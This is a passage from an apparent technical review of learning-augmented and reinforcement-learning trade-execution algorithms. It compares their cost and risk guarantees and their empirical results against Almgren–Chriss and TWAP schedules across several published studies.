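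The paper proves that with a fixed w, this algorithm cannot avoid the trade-off between consistency and robustness. It does better if the network also predicts the total remaining cost. After each step, the program checks whether the cost just incurred plus the new prediction matches the previous prediction, and it reduces the allowed distance from the trusted policy as errors accumulate. In theory this gives perfect consistency, and robustness approaches that of the trusted policy as the number of steps grows. But an order with five daily trades has few steps, and the check would be noisy, since one typical price move changes the value of the shares left unsold after the first day of the million-share schedule by $515,000.

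The average of two stable controllers can also be unstable. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen in linear systems whose state has more than one dimension. For an artificial example, suppose one rule halves the holdings of stocks A and B every day but also buys three shares of A for each share of B held at the start of the day. A second rule does the same with A and B swapped. Under either rule alone, both holdings eventually shrink toward zero. Under the average of the two, 100 shares of each stock become 200 the next day and 400 the day after.

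This cannot happen with a single stock, because an average of two rules that shrink the holding also shrinks it. If both rules sell everything in the last period, the average does too. But the result matters for a firm that sells a portfolio.

The 2022 paper's remedy is a trust weight that starts at 1 and can only fall, which gradually moves control to the trusted policy. The paper proves stability if the unknown nonlinear part of the system is small enough. It also tests the method on vehicle charging, using a network trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. On later days, when more people worked from home, the combined controller had an average total reward of 1,951, compared with 1,540 for the network alone.

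### Keeping within the budget at every step

None of these mixtures limits the cost at each moment during the order. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, add that requirement. After every step k of every trial, including during training, the learned policy must satisfy

cost so far ≤ (1 + a) × baseline's cost so far + bk

where a and b set how much extra cost the firm accepts. The policy maximises a separate reward subject to this rule. At each step, the program does the following:

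1. The network proposes an action, and the program calculates what the baseline would do in the current state.
2. The program multiplies the difference by a sensitivity factor, which is the most that one unit of deviation can add to present and future costs.
3. If the result exceeds the current allowance, the program moves the action towards the baseline's until it fits.
4. The program subtracts what the policy used and adds a new allowance for the next step. It adds more if the costs so far prove that there is room.

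The firm must know how quickly costs and future states can change with the current state and action, but it doesn't need a full model of the system. It must also know a minimum cost per step and a limit on how long the effects of a deviation last under the baseline. If its estimates are too cautious, the guarantee still holds, but the policy can't depart as far from the baseline.

The restarted Almgren–Chriss schedule meets the last requirement. If the policy has 100 extra shares after the first day, the restarted schedule reduces them to 53, 27, 11 and finally zero. A baseline with a fixed list of trades would carry all 100 to the end.

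In the million-share example, however, cautious estimates would leave the policy almost no freedom. The marginal impact cost of a sale of up to a million shares can be $4.75 a share. If the firm spreads the $43,500 budget evenly over five days and assumes no minimum cost, the policy can deviate by at most about 1,830 shares on the first day, compared with 99,600 under the exact calculation. The limits differ because the exact calculation accounts for how small changes in impact and risk cancel near the optimum, while the general method assumes that every share of deviation does the greatest possible harm.

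Yang and colleagues tested the method on scheduling computer workloads to reduce carbon emissions. Policies that used it never broke the cost rule, while ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning sometimes did. However, if the best unrestricted policy differs too much from the baseline, the rule reduces the achievable reward, and more training cannot recover the difference.

### The cost of the path not taken

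The rule compares the policy's cost with what the baseline would have cost. But the baseline did not control the system, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the states it would have reached never occur, so nobody can observe its cost. Their program instead uses a lower bound on that cost, equal to the observed cost minus the largest difference the deviations could have caused.

Observed market prices already include the effect of the trader's own sales, so estimating what the schedule would have cost requires correcting for that effect. Part of the correction is easy if permanent impact is linear. If the policy sells 91,600 fewer shares than scheduled on the first day, the price would have been about 2.3 cents lower under the schedule. The random price moves in Almgren and Chriss's model are the same under both plans.

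Temporary impact is harder to estimate. The policy sold 366,400 shares that day, at a concession of about 92 cents a share. The firm has to infer what the concession would have been if it had sold the schedule's 458,000 shares. Linear impact gives $1.145 a share, while a square-root curve fitted to the same 92-cent figure gives about $1.02. Over 458,000 shares, the difference is about $55,000, which is more than the $43,500 budget. The firm also doesn't observe the 92 cents directly, because ordinary price moves during the day affect the price it receives.

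Other traders' reactions to the policy also complicate the comparison. A buyer who appeared because the policy sold slowly might not have appeared under the schedule, and no correction to the price series can show this.

A firm can estimate the average difference in cost between the policy and the schedule by following the schedule exactly on a random half of its orders. If the shortfall of each order has a standard deviation of about $603,000, the firm needs roughly 1,500 orders in each group to reduce the standard error of that estimate to half the budget. Such a trial can't show whether the policy stayed within the budget on any particular order. In practice, a budget relative to the baseline limits modelled cost, so its reliability depends on the accuracy of the impact model.

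### What no trading algorithm can avoid

Better algorithms cannot remove the trade-off between doing well when forecasts are good and limiting losses when they are bad. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove this for one-way trading in *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems*. A trader must sell an asset at prices that arrive one at a time, without knowing when the last one will come. The prices stay between known limits, and the trades do not affect them. The trader receives a forecast of the highest price, and the benchmark is selling everything at the actual highest price.

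Let r be the upper price limit divided by the lower one, and let g be the robustness. The consistency of any deterministic algorithm is then at least

r / [ r/g + (r − 1)(1 − ln((r − 1)/(g − 1))/g) ]

Sun and colleagues also construct an algorithm that achieves this bound. The next table shows the proceeds it guarantees for prices between $40 and $60, as a fraction of the proceeds from selling everything at the highest price.

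| Guarantee for any forecast | Best possible guarantee for a correct forecast |
|---|---|
| 86.4% | 86.4% |
| 83.3% | 91.2% |
| 76.9% | 97.2% |
| 71.4% | 99.4% |
| 66.7% | 100% |

In the proof, the price climbs slowly from $40 and may fall back to $40 at any moment. To guarantee 76.9% of the highest price, the trader has to start selling by $52 and must have sold at least 39% of the asset by the time the price reaches $60. The trader can't know in advance whether the forecast of $60 is right, and if it is, these early sales bring in less than waiting to sell at $60 would have.

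Simple mixing does badly in a related problem, in which the trader must sell everything at once. Suppose the highest price is correctly forecast to be $45, and the best rule without a forecast is to wait for about $49. A trader who averages the two waits for $47, which the price never reaches, and may have to sell at $40.

These guarantees are too loose to use directly for execution. Even the best guarantee without a forecast allows a loss of 13.6% from the highest price, while the expected shortfall of the Almgren–Chriss schedule in the example is 1.8% of the order's starting value. The model also leaves out price impact.

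*Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. A large electricity user must buy a fixed amount by a known deadline and pays the market price plus a charge proportional to its largest single purchase. Like impact, the charge discourages concentrated trading, although it depends only on the largest purchase. The algorithm receives a suggested purchase for each period. In this paper, consistency measures the algorithm's cost relative to the cost of following the suggestions.

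Bibbens and colleagues prove that an algorithm that costs at most 1 + s times as much as following the suggestions must have a robustness of at least κ/(12(1 + s)), where κ is the highest possible price divided by the sum of the lowest price and the peak charge for perfectly even buying. The closer an algorithm's cost is guaranteed to stay to that of the suggestions, the weaker its protection if they are bad.

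A fixed mixture of the suggestions and a trusted algorithm does much worse than this lower bound, and its robustness can worsen in proportion to the number of periods. If the suggestions call for one huge purchase, the mixture makes a fixed fraction of it and incurs the charge. The paper's better algorithm follows the suggestions only until their accumulated cost reaches a budget, and caps each purchase. It matches the lower bound up to constant factors, which suggests that a cost budget and a limit on trades work well together.

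The constants are large, though. The main tests used real prices from four US electricity grids, with 96 periods per trial and κ = 192. For the version that balanced the two aims, the theoretical limit on cost is 4.7 times the cost of the suggestions, or 206 times the optimum if the suggestions are bad. Any purchasing plan would cost at most 288 times the optimum.

Actual performance was far better. The algorithms that used suggestions based on day-ahead prices came within about 20% of the optimum on average. The balanced version's average competitive ratio was about 22% lower than that of an equal mixture. When the researchers corrupted the suggestions, the mixture's costs rose in proportion to the corruption, while the new algorithm's rose more slowly.

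Buying the same amount in every period, the equivalent of TWAP, also did better on average than the paper's worst-case algorithm that uses no suggestions. A firm that chose its baseline only for its worst-case guarantee could therefore pay more on ordinary days than it would with a simple schedule.

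## Tests of learned agents that trade around a schedule

A deviation limit can cap the harm a learned agent does, but only an experiment can show whether the agent saves money. A useful experiment tests whether the agent stayed within its limit, whether its average cost was close to or below the baseline's, and whether its results became more spread out. The studies below measure average cost in detail and risk in less detail, and they give little information about how far the agent moved from the schedule on a typical order.

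### Recorded and simulated markets

Recorded data show how a market behaved without the agent's orders. A replay can still charge the agent for using up the best offers, because the recorded order book lists them. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* calls this direct impact. Indirect impact arises when other traders react to the agent. No replay can include it, because those traders never saw the agent's orders.

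Some researchers add a formula to the replay that shifts later prices after each of the agent's trades. Others build an artificial market whose traders respond. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* uses a market with three kinds of trader: some send random orders, some react to an imbalance between buyers and sellers in the order book, and one has a large position of its own to buy or sell. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) simulates an order book in which the flow of new orders depends on how many are already waiting.

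The tests also differ in how much freedom the agent has and in what happens to shares it has not traded by the deadline.

| Study | What the agent may trade at each step | Leftover shares | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendricks and Wilcox | 0 to 2 times the Almgren–Chriss amount | Final market order | Replay, with no lasting impact |
| de Witt and Pakkanen | 0 to 2 times a rate based on market volume | Penalty | Replay, with impact that fades |
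| Zaznov and colleagues | Up to 1% of the order | Forced final sale | Replay, with temporary and permanent impact |
| *RL-Exec* | Up to a set fraction of what is left | Valued at the market price | Replay, with impact that fades |
| Garcin and colleagues | Any amount, including purchases during a sale | Forced final sale | Simulated prices, with temporary impact |
| Espana and colleagues | None, half or all of the best offer | Final trade | Simulated order book that reacts |

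All of these agents have much more freedom than δ = 0.2 would give them.

### Doubling or skipping scheduled trades

Hendricks and Wilcox published the earliest of these tests in 2014. Their agent buys 100,000 or one million shares of a large South African company within 20, 40 or 60 minutes, trading every five minutes. They trained it on order books from the first half of 2012 and tested it on the second half. Their published results cover three companies.

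The agent learns by Q-learning, which builds a table with one entry for each combination of situation and action. The entry estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. After each trade, the program updates the entry:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

A situation consists of the time elapsed, the shares left, the spread and the volume on offer. The researchers divided each of the last three into five or ten levels. With five levels and four trading periods, there are 500 situations, and the agent's nine actions in each make 4,500 entries. With ten levels and twelve periods, there are 108,000 entries, so the agent has far less data for each one.

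On average, the agent's median shortfall was 4.8% lower than that of the Almgren–Chriss schedule. The average reduction was 10.3% for the best combination of order size, duration and number of levels, which used 20-minute orders. But when the results were also split by starting hour, the agent did worse than the schedule on average in 25 of the 96 combinations.

Most of the improvement came from orders that started at nine in the morning. It averaged about 27% for those orders and 1.7% for the other seven starting hours. One-hour orders that started at ten did 22% to 25% worse than the schedule. Hendricks and Wilcox note that the London market opens around then, which may disturb South African prices.

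The clearest reason for caution comes from 20-minute orders that started at four in the afternoon. The agent beat the schedule by 35% when its description of the market used five levels, but did 26% worse than the schedule when the description used ten. The companies, dates and permitted trades were the same in both tests. Chance probably explains much of both results.

Order size made little difference. For 20-minute orders with five levels, the improvement was 10.3% for 100,000 shares and 9.8% for a million, with the same standard deviation. If impact were a large part of the cost, a tenfold increase in order size should have changed the percentages considerably, so the replay may have understated the cost of large trades. It assumes that the order book recovers completely within five minutes, although the researchers checked that real books had returned to their earlier state within two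 minutes of a large trade.

The agent's results were also riskier:

| Length of order | Standard deviation, Almgren–Chriss | Standard deviation, agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| 40 minutes | 0.14% | 0.22% to 0.23% |
| 60 minutes | 0.14% | 0.26% |
| Average | 0.14% | 0.22% |

With δ = 1 and completion inside the limit, a policy with fixed deviations can at most double the schedule's standard deviation, here to 0.28%. The agent used more than half of the allowed increase on average and most of it on the longest orders. But the standard deviation could exceed 0.28% in this test, because the final market order can be of any size. Hendricks and Wilcox do not report how many shares the agent usually left for that order.

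In the table, the schedule's risk hardly changed when the deadline moved from 20 minutes to 60, which suggests that it did most of its buying in the first few periods. The agent's risk rose with the deadline, which would happen if the agent often waited for a narrower spread. Its training did not discourage waiting, because the reward included cost but not variance. Hendricks and Wilcox acknowledge that a trader might not accept the extra risk, and propose adding variance to the reward.

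The choice of the median also matters because a median does not change when the worst results get worse, and a large final order would show up in those results. A trader who compared only the medians would therefore see most of the benefit of waiting but little of the danger.

### A random policy within the same limit

De Witt and Pakkanen tested the same kind of freedom on a much larger scale. They used minute-by-minute data for about 400 American stocks in 2022, training on the first nine months and testing on the last three. The 4,900 test orders were worth about $21 billion in total, an average of $4.3 million each, and lasted from one minute to a full day.

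Every minute, the agent's factor multiplies a target rate, which is the number of shares left divided by the market volume still expected before the deadline. Because the rate depends on the shares actually left, this is a fraction limit with δ = 1. The reward penalizes unfinished orders. It also penalizes departures from the target rate, so the design combines a loose hard limit with a soft one.

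The researchers used PPO to train a standard network and a convolutional network, which detects patterns among neighbouring inputs. They also tested a policy that picks one of the nine factors at random every minute.

| Policy | Average shortfall (basis points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| TWAP | 7.01 | 0.90 |
| VWAP | 5.23 | 1.01 |
| Percentage of volume | 4.07 | 0.97 |
| Standard network | 3.78 | 0.93 |
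| Random factors | 3.77 | 0.96 |
| Convolutional network | 2.13 | 0.92 |

The convolutional network's shortfall was 59% lower than VWAP's, which is the comparison De Witt and Pakkanen emphasise. The random policy's shortfall was 28% lower than VWAP's without any learning, and the standard network did no better than the random policy. The convolutional network saved 1.9 basis points against the percentage-of-volume algorithm, the baseline closest to an agent that never adjusts the rate.

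They report that the convolutional network's advantage over VWAP, TWAP and the percentage-of-volume algorithm is statistically significant. If each policy had traded different orders, the standard errors in the table would support an advantage over VWAP and TWAP, but not over the percentage-of-volume algorithm or the random policy. All the policies traded the same orders, so a test of the order-by-order differences could be more precise, but the table gives only a separate error for each policy.

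The average adjustment was +18% for the standard network and +19% for the convolutional one, so both traded somewhat faster than the target rate. These averages do not measure how far the agents typically departed from the baseline, because adjustments in opposite directions cancel out. The random policy's average adjustment was almost exactly zero, although its typical adjustment was 56% in one direction or the other. Similarly, an agent could average +19% either by always trading a little faster or by switching between pausing and doubling.

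Both agents traded more heavily at the start of the order. De Witt and Pakkanen compare this pattern to the Almgren–Chriss schedule, but they did not test that schedule or a rule that always trades 19% faster than the target. Their results therefore cannot show how much of the saving came from reacting to the market and how much came simply from trading early.

Risk did not rise in this test. Multiplying each standard error by the square root of 4,900 gives a standard deviation of about 64 basis points for the convolutional network, 68 for percentage of volume and 71 for VWAP. But before calculating the standard errors, the researchers removed some orders as pathological and replaced the most extreme 1% of results at each end with milder values. This makes the averages more stable but also removes the losses that a deviation limit is meant to prevent.

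In a second experiment, de Witt and Pakkanen made random changes to the convolutional network's parameters and kept the best version for each of nine types of stock, defined by low, medium or high volatility and liquidity. The search tried 128,000 versions and found an improvement in training for all nine types. On new data, only four of the nine selected versions beat the original network, by 3% to 10%. The version for stocks with high volatility and low liquidity did 30% worse. Its trades were always within the permitted range, so the poor performance could not be detected by checking whether it had reached the limit.

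The results come entirely from simulation, although one of the two researchers works at Bank of America Securities. The researchers say live trading would add delays, partly filled orders and the reactions of other traders.

### Hard caps that ignore the schedule

Zaznov and colleagues put several learning methods under the same hard cap, so their test is useful for judging what a cap achieves by itself. Each agent sells a million shares in 1,000 steps and may sell up to 10,000 shares in any step. TWAP would sell 1,000 per step, so an agent can sell ten times as fast and finish in 100 steps. It can also wait, because the cap doesn't apply to the forced sale in the last step.

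The test uses recorded Nasdaq order books for ten stocks. The next table shows the equally weighted average of the published results across the stocks. Soft actor–critic and advantage actor–critic are two other standard reinforcement learning methods.

| Policy | Average shortfall (basis points) | Average standard deviation (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| TT-DAC-PS, the paper's own method | 2.8 | 20 |
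| Soft actor–critic | 3.5 | 19 |
| Almgren–Chriss | 5.7 | 23 |
| PPO | 21.4 | 38 |
| Advantage actor–critic | 21.5 | 38 |
| TWAP | 22.1 | 38 |

All four learned policies had the same cap, but two cost less than the Almgren–Chriss schedule and two cost almost four times as much. PPO did worse than the schedule on every stock. On Broadcom, its average shortfall was 0.65%, compared with 0.13% for the schedule. A cap of this kind doesn't keep an agent's cost or risk close to the schedule's.

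Small changes in training also had large effects. TT-DAC-PS uses the lower of two estimates of an action's future value, so that the agent is less likely to choose an action because of an overestimate. When Zaznov and colleagues removed the second estimate, the average shortfall rose from 0.12% to 0.47% on Broadcom and from 0.01% to 0.24% on Adobe. They trained each version with a single random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, so some of these differences might disappear or reverse with other seeds.

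TT-DAC-PS had a lower average cost than the schedule on eight stocks and the same cost on two, and its standard deviation was never higher. But Baker Hughes accounts for nearly half of the average saving and is the only stock for which the two confidence intervals are clearly separate.

TWAP's poor result suggests that falling prices may instead explain the savings. TWAP has the lowest expected cost in the Almgren–Chriss model, but it cost more than the Almgren–Chriss schedule on all ten stocks in this test, most likely because prices fell during many of the test orders. Seven of the ten stocks fell over the whole period covered by the data. In a falling market, any policy that sells faster will look better on both cost and risk. To find out whether the agent has learned more than to sell faster, a researcher would need to test it on purchases as well, or on a balanced mixture of rising and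 falling periods.

The comparison between learning methods may also be uneven. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, TT-DAC-PS and the fixed schedules were tested on about 100 orders, but the other learned policies were tested on about 2,000. If so, the policies did not all trade in the same market conditions.

*RL-Exec* has a cap on each trade but no requirement to sell everything. Its agent sells bitcoin, and the researchers trained it on data from January 2020 and tested it on 27 days in February. They ran ten sales on each day and averaged them, so that ten similar results from one afternoon would not count as ten independent pieces of evidence. The agent beat TWAP by more when it had more time:

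| Length of sale | Average gain over TWAP (basis points) | Days on which the agent won |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.3 | about two thirds |
| 60 minutes | 7.6 | more than four fifths |
| 120 minutes | 23.0 | 96% |

These gains are hard to compare with those of a seller who must finish. The program values any bitcoin left unsold at the deadline at the market price, so an agent that keeps a tenth of its bitcoin avoids the fees and impact of selling that tenth and incurs only a mild penalty. A seller who must finish would have to sell that tenth too and bear the full cost, probably at a bad price because little time is left.

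The agent's daily results also varied more than TWAP's, which the paper attributes to its opportunistic timing. The paper makes no claim about how the agent compares with the Almgren–Chriss schedule, because a fair comparison would require estimates of risk and impact for that exchange. The agent still outperformed TWAP on average when the researchers halved or doubled the strength of impact in their formula, or the time that impact takes to fade.

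### An agent trained against the Almgren–Chriss result

The test by Garcin and colleagues has no deviation limit, so it shows how an agent trades without one. The agent sells 1,000 shares at $100 over five days, in 100 steps, and its only constraint is that it must hold zero shares at the end.

To train the agent, the researchers run it and the Almgren–Chriss schedule on the same simulated price path. If the agent does better than the schedule's expected result on that path, the program makes the agent more likely to repeat its choices. The comparison removes much of the effect of luck from the training signal, because a rise in the price increases the proceeds of both.

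They trained separate agents for different correlations between price moves. The next table shows three of them. The first column of results is for a market in which each move has a correlation of −0.19 with the next move of the same length, and the last is for a correlation of +0.23. Each figure is a certainty equivalent, the fixed loss that the trader would consider exactly as bad as the uncertain result, so it includes both cost and risk. For this order, $10 is one basis point.

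| Policy | Negative correlation | No correlation | Positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for negative correlation | $900 | $1,062 | $1,116 |
| Trained for no correlation | $1,014 | $1,035 | $1,090 |
| Trained for positive correlation | $1,038 | $1,073 | $1,035 |
| Almgren–Chriss | $996 | $1,034 | $1,106 |

An agent trained for the correct correlation between price moves saved $96 or $71 compared with the schedule, or about 10 and 7 basis points. An agent trained for a correlation that did not exist lost $28 or $39, and one trained for the reverse of the actual correlation lost $10 or $42. The gains from the correct correlation are larger than the losses from a wrong one, but a firm also has to consider how often each would occur. If price moves are usually independent, the agent loses money most of the time.

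In the second row, the agent trained for independent moves matched the schedule's result in the market it was trained for, to within the margin of error. In the other two markets, it was $18 worse in one and about $16 better in the other, and both differences are several times the margin of error. An agent that followed the schedule would have matched it in all three markets, so this agent had learned a different way of selling that happens to be equally good when price moves are independent. A firm therefore cannot conclude from equal average results that an agent stays close to the baseline.

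The agent can depart far from the schedule in a single sale. On one path with positive correlation, the price fell steadily from $100 to $85. The agent sold all 1,000 shares well ahead of schedule, then sold another 270 short and bought them back at the end for less. It made $2,483 more than the schedule would have. Any limit with δ of 1 or less, combined with completion inside the limit, would have ruled out the short position and the profit from it.

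On another path, the price fell on the first day and the agent had sold nearly everything by the end of the second. The price then recovered, and the agent finished $569 behind. On the median path in this market, it was $10 behind. Its whole advantage therefore came from a small number of strong trends. A firm that tried such an agent on a few dozen orders could be misled, because it might see only small losses or one large gain.

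With negative correlation, a price that has just fallen is likely to recover, so the agent sold more slowly than the schedule, sometimes keeping about 200 shares until the last few steps. This worked on most paths, and the median gain was $215. But when the price kept falling, the agent was still holding those shares, and in one of the worst 1% of cases it finished $863 behind the schedule.

The correlations in the test are stronger than traders can expect to find, and they are the same for moves over minutes, hours and days. The agents also knew the correlation exactly. Garcin and colleagues relaxed that assumption by estimating the correlation and volatility from a single simulated price path. The estimates were about 20% off, and the agent kept roughly three quarters of its advantage over the schedule. However, the simulated market followed the assumed kind of process. The researchers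 acknowledge that in real markets the correlation may change over time or take a form that the model cannot represent.

### An order book that reacts

Espana and colleagues test an agent in a simulated market where its own trades affect what happens next. The simulator treats each price in the order book as a queue. Traders add orders, cancel them, or trade against them at rates that depend on the length of the queue. When the queue at the best price is empty, the price can move by one tick, the smallest allowed change. The rates come from trading in France Télécom shares between 2010 and 2012.

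Price impact in this market depends on trade size in an unusual way. If a buyer takes the entire best offer, the price jumps and then tends to fall back. If the buyer takes half of it, the price does not move immediately but tends to drift upwards. The Almgren–Chriss model does not include this effect, so a learned policy could discover something the model leaves out.

The agent must buy 25 units, each about the size of an average order, within ten minutes. Every 25 seconds it can buy nothing, half of the best offer or all of it. It uses a double deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network and uses a second network to avoid overestimating the value of an action. The researchers trained the agent on about 500,000 simulated orders and tested it on 20,000 more.

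The tests compare the agent with TWAP, which is the Almgren–Chriss schedule for a trader who ignores risk, and with simple rules that buy a fixed fraction of the best offer at regular intervals. The next table converts three of the results into cents per unit, where one tick is one cent.

| Policy | Average cost per unit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| TWAP | 1.46 cents | 2.6 cents |
| Half of the best offer at every step | 1.37 cents | 1.5 cents |
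| Learned agent | 1.04 cents | 2.5 cents |

The agent cost 29% less than TWAP on average, a saving of less than half a tick per unit, and its risk was slightly lower. It cost 24% less than the simple rule, but its standard deviation was two thirds higher. Whether it improves on that rule therefore depends on how much the trader dislikes risk, and Espana and colleagues trained it for a trader who is indifferent to risk.

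Averaged over all the test orders, the agent's purchases follow nearly a straight line, much like TWAP, but the researchers warn against reading too much into that. On individual orders, the agent buys quickly when there is a lot on offer and waits when there is not, so the time it takes to finish varies widely. TWAP would buy one unit at each step. An agent that often buys several units or none would constantly break a limit of δ = 0.2, even though its average path would satisfy it, so a firm has to check each order separately.

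The agent failed to finish on time in 0.045% of the tests, or about nine orders out of 20,000, and had 1.44 units left on average in those cases. The test included the cost of buying the remainder in one extra trade. This is a good result, given that only a penalty discouraged the policy from running late. But the test market followed the same rules as the training market, and an unfinished order is most likely when trading conditions suddenly change.

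The simulated book reacts to the agent's trades, but it responds to an empty queue in the same way whether one large buyer or several unrelated traders emptied it. The simulation therefore cannot show what would happen if other traders noticed that someone was buying every 25 seconds and began to trade ahead of the order. A simulated market with a separate strategic trader comes closer to testing this, although that trader's behaviour still depends on its designer's assumptions.

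### Comparing policies on the same prices

The choice of market also affects how many tests a firm needs. Suppose it wants to test whether an agent with δ = 0.2 saves one basis point, or $5,000, on the million-share order, and wants a standard error of $2,500 on the estimated saving. The shortfall has a standard deviation of about $603,000, so if the agent and the schedule trade on separate price paths, each needs about 116,000 simulated orders.

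If the agent and the schedule trade on the same price paths, most of the effect of random price moves cancels out of the comparison. For an agent that completes the order within the limit and does not react to prices, only the price-driven difference calculated earlier remains, and its standard deviation is at most about $121,000. About 2,300 paths are then enough. Using the same paths helps more when the limit is tighter.

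Replayed data suit this method because the recorded prices are the same for both policies before the program adds their impact, but these data leave out indirect impact. In a market that reacts, the two policies start from the same order book, but their different trades soon lead to different orders from other traders. The results are then less correlated, so the firm needs more tests. Espana and colleagues could run 20,000 because a simulated order costs almost nothing.

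A real order can be traded only once, by the agent or by the schedule. But while the schedule trades a live order, a firm can have the agent propose trades and record how often δ = 0.2 would have changed them. The firm could then answer the first of the three questions without risking money on the agent's trades. It could answer the other two only roughly, because nobody would have reacted to the proposed trades.
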